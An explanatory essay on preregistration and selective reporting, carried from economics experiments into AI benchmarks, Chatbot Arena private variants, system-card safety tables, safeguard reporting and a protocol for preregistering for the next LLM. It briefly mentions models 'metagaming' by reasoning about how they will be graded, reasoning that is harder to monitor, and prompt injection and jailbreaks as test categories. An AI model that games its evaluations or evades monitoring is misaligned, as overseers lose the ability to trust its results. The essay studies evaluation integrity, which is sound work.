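The first study compared experimental working papers from 2011 to 2018 with and without a plan. Journals had published 44% of those with a plan and 54% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But 27% of those with a plan had appeared in one of the top five economics journals, against 12% of the others. This makes a general prejudice against planned work look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that a plan helps, because stronger researchers may have adopted plans sooner.

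The second study surveyed researchers who run experiments. They most often said that a plan took two to four weeks to write, and a third said that it saved at least as much time later. Eight in ten said that writing a plan had led to discoveries that improved the project. Only 23% of those contacted replied, and researchers who favor such plans may have been more likely to answer. Still, the answers fit the experience of the Congo team, which found gaps in its measures while writing the mock report, though too late to fix all of them.

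Ofosu and Posner also read 195 plans registered up to 2016. Nine in ten stated a clear hypothesis, and eight in ten had at least three of the four elements the researchers looked for: the hypothesis, the outcome, the treatment and the statistical model. But many of the papers that followed included results that weren't in the plan and didn't always label them clearly, much as the COMPare auditors had found in medicine.

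That is a problem for the non-binding rule. Suppose that the 200 fishers in the example above hide their changes while the honest researchers declare theirs. Of the positive results that appear to follow a plan, 17% are then false, against 5% of those with a declared change. Readers who trusted the first group more would be trusting the less reliable results. If plans are non-binding, someone therefore needs to compare the paper with the plan, which is much easier when the plan is as exact as the Congo code.

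Olken had doubted that p-hacking was bad enough to justify strict rules. The main evidence was an earlier study by Brodeur and others of more than 50,000 test results in three leading journals. It suggested that between 10% and 20% of the significant results should have been insignificant, but found no sign of this in randomised trials. Later, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, looked only at randomised trials and found less p-hacking in registered studies with a complete plan. That difference could hardly exist if trials had no p-hacking.

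They also found that registrations often include no plan, or one too vague to constrain researchers. Miguel's figures from the American Economic Association's trial registry are consistent with this. The registry held over 4,200 studies by January 2021, but only 45% of the new prospective entries since 2017 included an analysis plan. For the rest, researchers who had not filed a plan elsewhere could still choose covariates, subgroups and cut-offs after seeing the data.

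## AI developers: which benchmark and safety results reach the published table

In the trials and field experiments, researchers could choose among outcomes. AI developers can also choose which model to enter in a table, because training produces many slightly different versions.

The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from contests between pairs. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

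1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 10 points therefore means winning 51% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can enter a model in Arena before releasing it. Arena gives the model an anonymous label, collects votes, sends the developer the score privately and removes the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many variants this way at once. Only the variant they released got a row on the leaderboard.

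The researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, along with the models' own answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta variants on Arena's vision leaderboard brought the company's total to 43. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't measure what Meta gained by choosing among them.

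They simulated the gain instead, using imaginary variants with scores scattered around 1,200. The best score rises with the number of variants, for the same reason that the best four rows of 12 look better than the average row. But the paper gives incompatible figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in its summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. The standard deviation would then have to be about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. The simulated gain depends heavily on this spread, which the researchers had to assume.

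Their live test is more informative. Cohere entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Cohere also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version of the larger model.

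The leaderboard's operators objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point gain came from an arbitrary spread, which is correct. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. They also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

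An 11-point gain is plausible if the scores are fairly precise. But the margins on the two identical Cohere entries imply a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 50 identical copies with errors that large would score about 25 points too high on average. The error may also shrink more slowly than LMArena suggests. If votes from before the release still count, a model with 3,000 of those and 2,000 new ones would keep three-fifths of an 11-point error, or 6.6 points.

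New votes correct only for luck, so a variant that really suits Arena's voters better keeps its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if the voters' favourite is also the model the public gets. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's announcement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena responded by adding the version Meta had released for download.

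LMArena had also pointed out that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. This reply disappointed Willison, because a developer who can test dozens of models and release the top scorer has still picked the best result. His objection seems right, because even if the published score accurately reflects that model's votes, readers don't know how many other models the developer tested.

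Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. The table compares them with the policy of Arena (formerly LMArena), *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026.

| Requested change | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every submitted score, with no retractions | Developers still get scores for unreleased models privately and may withdraw those models. They cannot stop the test of a public model once it starts. |
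| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No stated number. Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints". |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Show models to voters at fairer rates | "Typically uniform" among public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

In its reply, LMArena had promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Under the broader but vaguer rule it eventually adopted, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes. Arena does not promise to publish how many variants the developer tried.

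To prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 mismatch, Arena also requires developers who want a leaderboard score shortly before a release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* already included this rule. It also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The later version no longer mentions that choice.

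### Safety rows in successive system cards

On Arena, somebody else at least runs the test. In a system card, a developer's safety report on its own model, the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to print. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and updated its results in August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. These are some of the changes:

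| Safety results | What happened to them | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks, built from difficult real conversations | Kept | They had earlier replaced "Standard" tests that were nearly saturated |
| Prompt injection: "Connectors" | Dropped | Saturated by recent models |
| Prompt injection: "Search and Function-Calling" | Dropped | Saturated by recent models |
| Prompt injection: attacks by the automated tester GPT-Red | Kept | Introduced with GPT-5.6 |
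| Suite of alignment tests | Added, then partly revised on 22 September | An appendix gives Astra's results on the revised tests |
| Plot comparing measures of "metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded | Removed on 9 September | To reduce confusion |
| HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Values corrected on 22 September | The earlier runs were misconfigured |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. A test is saturated when recent models all score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation is a good reason to drop a row, and OpenAI named both rows it dropped.

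The last published scores only partly fit the explanation. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of the GPT-5.6 models) scored 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 on function-calling. Astra may well have closed that gap, and one final score would have shown whether it did. OpenAI also reported Astra's 99.99% on one of the GPT-Red tests, even though it called that result saturated. A written rule, such as dropping a row once two successive models pass 99% and printing both scores, would let readers check each removal. The GoBifo researchers wished they had written a similar rule for survey questions with almost no variation.

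Keeping a row's name doesn't mean keeping its contents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* has these two rows among its Production Benchmarks, where each figure is the share of responses that were safe:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
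| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The dated columns are good practice, because a model can change several times under one name. But OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets also change, so readers should generally not compare these scores with those in earlier cards. OpenAI retests older models for each new table, often in their latest versions. That makes comparisons within a table fairer, but readers still can't compare scores across cards to see whether safety has improved since the spring.

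The choice of prompts can also favour a new model. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models handled poorly, and a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) by attacking past GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 10% of all prompts, with no overlap. A tester who keeps only the prompts the old model failed will score the old model 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is smaller than in this example. OpenAI says in the card that it expected the older models to do worse on the jailbreaks for this reason, but a reader who sees only the table could mistake the whole gap for progress.

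OpenAI did include some unwelcome results in the Astra card. It reported near the top that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and it kept a row on hateful images in which Astra scored slightly lower, though not significantly.

Anthropic's cards also include unfavorable results. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported that the model had become worse at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website, and was still working on the model itself. A later row on self-harm would therefore need to note which system prompt was used, because a better score could come from the prompt alone.

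In the next card of the same line, for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the new models matched or beat Mythos 5 at hacking across the company's internal evaluation suite. Mythos 5.1 also clearly beat Opus 5 on "almost all" the cyber evaluations in the card, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, so Anthropic printed at least one row without a clear lead. But readers can't assume that the internal suite and the published rows cover the same tests. A list of the suite's tests, published before the runs, would show whether they do.

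OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how much they publish. Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's card, complained that the card lacked many things that Anthropic includes. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's card, gives that card's length as more than 200 pages. Readers can compare the two developers only on the rows that both cards include.

### Safeguards on or off

A model can score low on a test of dangerous chemistry because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish results both before and after adding safeguards. The first kind shows what an attacker could get by stealing the model or breaking its defences, and the second shows whether the defences work. Writing for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, they found that developers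 of models from 2024 and early 2025 followed no common practice:

| Developer and model | Safety results published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Before only, from "low-refusal" versions it did not clearly define |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | After only |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | After only, and basic |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A general statement about chemical and biological risk |
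| DeepSeek, R1 | None |

Their own small experiment shows why one column is not enough. They measured four models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with multiple-choice questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. A table with only the refusal results would have made o1 and Gemini look alike, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker more hazardous knowledge.

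By 2026, describing safeguards as "on" or "off" had become too simple. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety tests without system-level safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen for harmful requests, but with the model's refusal training intact. It ran the tests for users under 18 with teen protections in place. For some dangerous capabilities, it counts refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model could do. An outside review, *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that this may explain the few large jumps in the biology results. This explanation is reasonable, because a model that refuses more often will score higher under that rule even if it has learned no biology.

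Anthropic sells the same model as Mythos 5.1 and, with classifiers added, as Fable 5.1. The classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 caused trouble for outside testers. Readers of benchmark scores normally assume that one model wrote all the answers.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Fable 5, reports that classifiers screened each prompt first. A flagged prompt got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, only a separate log entry recorded the switch. A tester who missed that entry would have credited some of Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

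McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard that covers much of this. They consulted 23 experts and produced a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports. It asks developers to state:

- the exact model version, and which safeguards were active during the test
- the number of test items and runs, the scoring method and the uncertainty
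- what result would show that the model has, or lacks, a worrying capability
- what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer pre-registered those conditions

The standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues lets developers withhold details that could help an attacker if they show them to an independent body and print a statement from it. The last item on the summary checklist requires developers only to say whether they pre-registered, so an honest "no" would satisfy it. No item requires them to list the tests they ran and left out. McCaslin and colleagues discuss selective disclosure, citing the Arena study, and warn that it could spread to safety results. Their standard makes each printed row much easier to judge, but a developer could follow it fully and still leave out an unfavourable row.

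### METR's blank thresholds

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* goes further, because it ties the numbers to action. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote it as a template for developers whose models are still well behind the leaders. Part of it looks like this:

| Category | Threshold | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | ProtocolQA: ____ | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
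| | BioLP-Bench: ____ | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Cyberattack | eyeballvul: ____ | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench: ____ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The Oregon researchers left cells blank for results. Here the developer fills them before testing with the lowest score that would cause concern, set well below the reference scores. A developer that adopts the template commits to testing its most advanced models during development and before release, and to publishing their scores with every release. It also reports to an outside auditor every three to six months.

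If a model reaches even one threshold, the developer must tell its chief executive and the auditor, and stricter measures take effect immediately, including more intensive testing and tighter security. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting those tests that its security is adequate, it must halt further frontier development. None of the blank tables in medicine or economics committed anyone to act on a bad result.

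The developer may still change the benchmarks or thresholds. An internal committee has to approve any change at least two weeks ahead, and the developer publishes the change when it is adopted, with a change log and links to old versions. A developer that expected its next model to score 31% against a threshold of 30% could raise the threshold to 35% first, and the public would see the change only once it was in force.

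The thresholds also need scoring rules. METR's reference figure for o1-preview on ProtocolQA is based on the most common of 32 answers, while its figure for o1 on BioLP-Bench is based on single attempts. Both models were tested with safeguards on. A developer that wrote only "50%" in the blank could later choose whichever method gave the lower score. METR labels the document an example draft, and it does not bind anyone who hasn't adopted it.

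### Changing the model until it passes

A developer can publish a table's layout in advance, fill every cell as promised and still get a flattering result by changing the model until it scores well. Tests are often meant to prompt such changes, and a developer that finds its model helping with fraud ought to retrain it. But a pass after many rounds of testing and retraining is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

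Part of the problem is that a developer who tests several versions of a model can pass by luck. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it fails at most 10 of 500 listed prompts, or 2%. Suppose also that every version it trains has a true failure rate of 3% on prompts of this kind. Each version then has an 11.5% chance of passing. If the developer tries ten versions and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.885^10, or about 70%. The published cell will show 2% or less, as promised. Testing the chosen version once on 500 new prompts would show that it had passed by luck, since it would fail about 3% of them on average. New votes on Arena after a release provide the same check.

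New prompts of the same kind won't help if the developer has trained the model on that kind of prompt. Singh and colleagues gave models further training with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. This objection hardly matters for a blank safety table, because its rows are usually fixed tests too.

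Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests away from training, as OpenAI did for Astra. An attacker model that had produced no training data wrote half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The blank table could include a column for whether each test influenced training, so that this information appears beside the score.

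The other gap is the choice of version, as with Meta's Llama 4 entry. Academic papers are often too vague about versions and settings for a reader to notice a swap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Fixing an exact version name in the column heading prevents a swap, but it doesn't show whether the developer picked that version after trying 26 others in private.

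## Fixing the rows before the models exist

A researcher who lists exact model versions as the rows of a table may also find that some are withdrawn before the study is published. In May 2026 xAI withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast, six months after releasing it. Willison quotes a developer who had just moved a project to that model and got less than two weeks' notice.

The other problem with existing models is that anyone can run them before registering a study. A drug trial has no data when the trialists register it, but a researcher can privately run a whole AI study on Tuesday and register it on Wednesday. The timestamp would be correct, but readers couldn't tell that the researcher already knew the results.

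Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address both problems by registering a rule for choosing the large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

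Some studies use a model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of documents. In such a study, a researcher can reword the instructions or change the settings until the labels support the desired conclusion, then report only that version.

### Two tasks with nothing to find

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews of scientific papers as written by a human or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews is taken to be 0%. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

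They ran each task in 11 configurations. Some used leading instructions, such as telling the model that polished wording might be a sign of AI. Others kept the plain instructions and changed the randomness settings, or gave the model ten items at a time. They counted a false finding, or "hack", when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

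They first tried all this on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, thresholds and rules for invalid answers. Eligible models were "mid-tier conversational models" from the same four companies, released after registration and listed on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. The rule excluded mini, lite and special-purpose versions. If more than half of a model's answers were invalid, they would discard its results.

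Grok 4.20 was the first eligible release on OpenRouter, so its result was the confirmatory one. Five later releases were exploratory follow-ups: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### What failed to carry over

GPT 5.4, the last model released before registration, had produced seven false findings. Six of them disappeared on Grok 4.20:

| Task | Configuration | GPT 5.4 (%) | Grok 4.20 (%) | Carried over? |
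|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Leading instructions, with rules for unclear cases | 4 | 2 | No |
| Diaries | Plain | 56 | 48 | No |
| Diaries | Plain, narrower choice of words | 55 | 50 | No |
| Diaries | Plain, high randomness | 54 | 57.9 | Yes |
| Diaries | Ten at a time | 55 | 50 | No |
| Diaries | Ten at a time, narrower choice of words | 53 | 52 | No |
| Diaries | Ten at a time, high randomness | 55 | 46.5 | No |

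This evidence is weaker than the count of six out of seven makes it look. All six diary rows use plain instructions on the same 100 pairs, so they overlap heavily, and none of them used leading wording.

GPT 5.4 also wasn't among the existing models that Thomas and colleagues named in their registration. They write that this does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven findings come from that model. Replacing it with GPT 5.3 Chat, the newest of the others, gives five false findings, none of which recurred on Grok 4.20. Using the unregistered model therefore made their result look slightly worse.

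The researchers made the same comparison between each model and its successor, skipping any that gave no valid answers. These are the false findings that failed to carry over:

| Task | Before registration | GPT 5.4 to Grok 4.20 | Later models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 14 of 20 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Diaries | 19 of 27 | 5 of 6 | 8 of 11 | 32 of 44 (73%) |

The two totals are almost equal but mean different things. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the diary task, 24% of all valid results crossed the threshold, and 27% of those that crossed it did so again on the next model. Crossing once barely predicted crossing again, so most of these findings look like flukes. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The protocol removed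 the flukes, but any repeat run that the researcher had to report would do the same.

The reviews are a better test of whether a misleading configuration works on the next model. Only 12% of valid results crossed the threshold there, but 26% of those that did crossed it again on the next model. Giving models ten reviews at a time produced false findings on Gemini 3 Flash Preview (3%), Claude Opus 4.6 (3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13%) in succession, but not on the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0%). Models can therefore share a weakness even when they come from different developers.

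Waiting for a newer model without registering would not be enough. Grok 4.20 produced five false findings, four of them in configurations that had given none on GPT 5.4. A researcher free to search configurations on the new model could have published any of the five.

To check whether the protocol also removes real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model confirmed these effects about as often as a second run of the same model did. In a real study, though, nobody knows the right answer, and a finding might vanish on the next model because that model measures less accurately.

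### Loopholes in the rule

Thomas and colleagues want a rule precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies, though parts of their own rule are not that precise. Olken similarly wants a plan precise enough for two programmers to produce the same variable from it.

"Mid-tier" is the vaguest part. It appears in their account of what they registered but not in their detailed list of criteria. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* describes the model as xAI's flagship, which doesn't sound mid-tier. Price doesn't clarify the term either. Claude Opus 4.8 also counted as mid-tier, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it cost $25 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces), about four times the price of Grok 4.5.

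The release date is a bigger problem, because Grok 4.20 was available before the registration. xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) lists it on xAI's own service from 10 March, 15 days before Thomas and colleagues registered. OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026) lists a beta version from 12 March. The 31 March date that made the model eligible comes from OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20*, and Google Cloud gives 14 April for its own service. One company's release can also have two dates, as when Grok 4.5 reached users in the European Union nine days after its launch elsewhere.

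The claim that the confirmatory model did not exist at registration is wrong. Nothing suggests that the researchers tried the model early, and choosing it didn't help them. If they had used Claude Opus 4.7 instead, all seven false findings would have disappeared. But a less honest researcher could have spent two weeks finding a configuration that worked on Grok 4.20, registered it, and waited for OpenRouter to add the model.

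Some people get access even earlier. OpenRouter's *Sherlock Dash Alpha* (2025) was an early snapshot of Grok 4.1 Fast under a false name, open to the public four days before the launch. LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, defined a model as unreleased if its weights weren't open and no public service offered it (quoted in Willison, 2024). That definition would have ruled out Grok 4.20, but it doesn't clearly cover a disguised model. It also doesn't address a developer's own staff, who can use a model long before anyone else. Readers have to trust researchers who say they had no early access.

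A model can also change or disappear after the rule has picked it. OpenRouter's page for Grok 4.20 gives separate benchmark scores for versions "0309" and "0309 v2". With reasoning on, v2 scores higher on the science test GPQA Diamond (91.1% against 88.5%) and lower on Terminal-Bench Hard (37.9% against 40.9%). Two people who report "Grok 4.20" may therefore have tested different versions. Names that end in "latest" are worse because they switch to each new model automatically, although OpenRouter returns the name of the model it used.

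A model's withdrawal can be just as hard to notice. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, requests for Grok 4.1 Fast now go to Grok 4.3. When told to consider evidence that a review might be AI-generated, Grok 4.1 Fast labelled 6% of the reviews as AI, while Grok 4.3 labelled none. A sceptic who repeated the Grok 4.1 Fast test through xAI today would get Grok 4.3's answers under the old name, and might accuse the researchers of a mistake.

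One of the 14 existing models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, has no results. Thomas and colleagues attribute blank cells to invalid answers. But Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gives 9 March as its withdrawal date, so the model may have been withdrawn before they tried to run it.

The researcher also chooses when to register, so someone who could guess which company would release next could pick a configuration that misleads that company's models. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each company alone, at least half of the false findings still failed to carry over, though some of these groups were very small. Someone registering on a random date would wait a median of 10.3 days, which makes the protocol practical but also makes it easy to try again. If each false finding has a 27% chance of carrying over, and the findings are independent, a researcher who registers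 five has a 79% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.73^5).

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes two defences that registries have: software that flags registrations that are too similar, and links between similar studies registered within days of each other. These could catch five near-copies registered in a week, but they might miss a researcher who registers one a month and abandons the failures, unless the registry eventually makes every plan public.

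### A vague rule and a precise one

Suppose that two people receive this rule on 25 March 2026:

*Use the next mid-tier conversational model that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI releases.*

One person picks Grok 4.20 based on OpenRouter's date. Another objects that Grok 4.20 is a flagship model released on 10 March, and instead picks Google's Gemma 4 31B, which OpenRouter added on 2 April. Both choices are defensible, so a researcher who had tried both models could choose whichever gave the better result.

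A precise rule can use the fields in OpenRouter's public list of models. According to its OpenRouter documentation, "created" is the time when a model was added, and each model has a permanent name that never changes. For the four companies, that name usually ends in a date. The rule could then read:

1. Consider only entries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that produce text and nothing else.
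2. Both the "created" time and the date in the permanent name must be later than the registration. An entry with no date in its name is ineligible.
3. The output price on the day of listing must be between $5 and $30 per million tokens.
4. Take the eligible entry with the earliest "created" time. If more than half of its answers are invalid, take the next.
5. Save a copy of the entry, and the model name returned with each answer.

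Here is that rule applied to entries in a copy of the OpenRouter list from April 2026:

| Entry | Added | Date in name | Output price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 Pro Preview | 30 March | 30 March | $0 | Out: produces audio |
| Grok 4.20 | 31 March | 9 March | $6 | Out: version too old |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 31 March | 9 March | $6 | Out: version too old |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April | 2 April | $0.38 | Out: too cheap |
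| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 3 April | 3 April | $0.35 | Out: too cheap |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Fast) | 7 April | 7 April | $150 | Out: too expensive |

Two people applying this rule would both still be waiting in mid-April. They would probably both choose Claude Opus 4.7 when it arrived on the 16th, if it cost about the same as Opus 4.8.

The words "on the day of listing" matter because Grok 4.20's output price has since fallen from $6 to $2.50. The last row shows a remaining weakness, which is that an old model listed again at an ordinary price would qualify. Claude Opus 4.6 (Fast) is a quicker version of a model released in February, with the same abilities, and only the price limit excludes it. Such a rule is also much easier to write after seeing the list, so a researcher should try a draft on the previous few months of releases before registering it.

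### Deciding about a model that already exists

Thomas and colleagues can use the next release in place of the current one because they are studying reviews and diets, and the model is only their instrument. A safety evaluation measures the model itself. A developer deciding this week whether to release model A needs results for model A, and a good score from its successor in two months won't show that A was safe. The developer has also had A in-house throughout training, so it can run any test privately before registering the test.

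A rule for which models get rows is more useful to an outside evaluator. The evaluator could register a set of tests and commit to running them on every model that four named developers release in the next year, with one row for each. None of those developers could then keep a bad model out of the table, and the evaluator couldn't drop a row after seeing the score. But the results would come too late to inform the decision to release each model.

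## Drawing up and timestamping a blank table for an AI safety evaluation

A bank that plans to launch a chatbot next month needs results for that chatbot, so its evaluators can't wait for a future model and have to write a plan for a model they could already have tested. Of five recent proposals that might help them, only two would fix the rows of the final table, and one of those does so almost incidentally.

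### Five proposals

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices a researcher can make when testing a model, including the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the randomness settings, the number of retries, the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers, and the measure to report. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 combinations of these choices in a test of anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen earlier. Depending on the combination, models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

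Horton and colleagues argued that registration brings little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but they cost too much to repeat until one works. At Horton's price and speed, a researcher could run all 2,430 combinations in about 20 hours for $2,430 and publish the best. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to register exact model versions and full prompts, and to say how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Anyone who plans to compare several models or prompts must list and report them all, which fixes those rows of the table.

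*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the third phase and explain any deviations in the final report. The full paper, *PREP-Eval*, criticizes developers' system cards for disclosing very little about whether a model was also tested on other, unreported benchmarks. But none of its own steps explicitly includes listing the rows to report. Evaluators may also explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before running the planned analysis. Trial statisticians do something similar in a blind review, but they don't know which patients took the drug, whereas an evaluator looking at a model's answers can see how well it did.

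*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published scores and flags what is missing from them. The system leaves commitments made before measurement to registries, but it has a field for a link to the plan. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks covered. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers seem to have added the field themselves and may have had no source to fill it from.

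PRML is a small file format for recording a claim before a test. According to its creator's funding appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, an evaluator fills in nine fields, including the metric, the pass mark and the dataset, then hashes and timestamps the file. Each file fixes a single claim, so a developer could create twelve files and show readers only the four whose claims passed, unless all twelve were in a public registry. METR's template also fixes pass marks, but for a whole set of tests.

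*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closest to proposing a blank table. The network's ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document defines preregistration as approving the experiments and "draft reports of results" before preparing the model for testing. A draft report of results that don't yet exist must contain blank tables or something very like them. But the definition appears in the glossary rather than among the recommended steps, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the draft. The document also covers only automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave.

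| Proposal | What the evaluator fixes before the run | Are the reported rows fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | Goals, methods, metrics and analysis | Only if the evaluator chooses to list them |
| Vaccaro's template | Models, prompts, settings, main outcome and test | Yes, for every planned comparison |
| Evaluation Cards | Nothing | No |
| PRML | One metric, dataset and pass mark per file | One at a time |
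| International network | The experiments and a draft report | In effect, but not publicly |

### A blank table for a bank's chatbot

Suppose the bank hires an outside evaluator to test its chatbot, and the evaluator has five tests in mind. The model, benchmarks and results below are all invented.

The evaluator starts with the title, which has to identify exactly what is being tested: *Unsafe behaviour by Assistant A, build 2026-11-02, with the bank's system prompt and all filters on.* A later build, or the same build without its filters, would need its own table.

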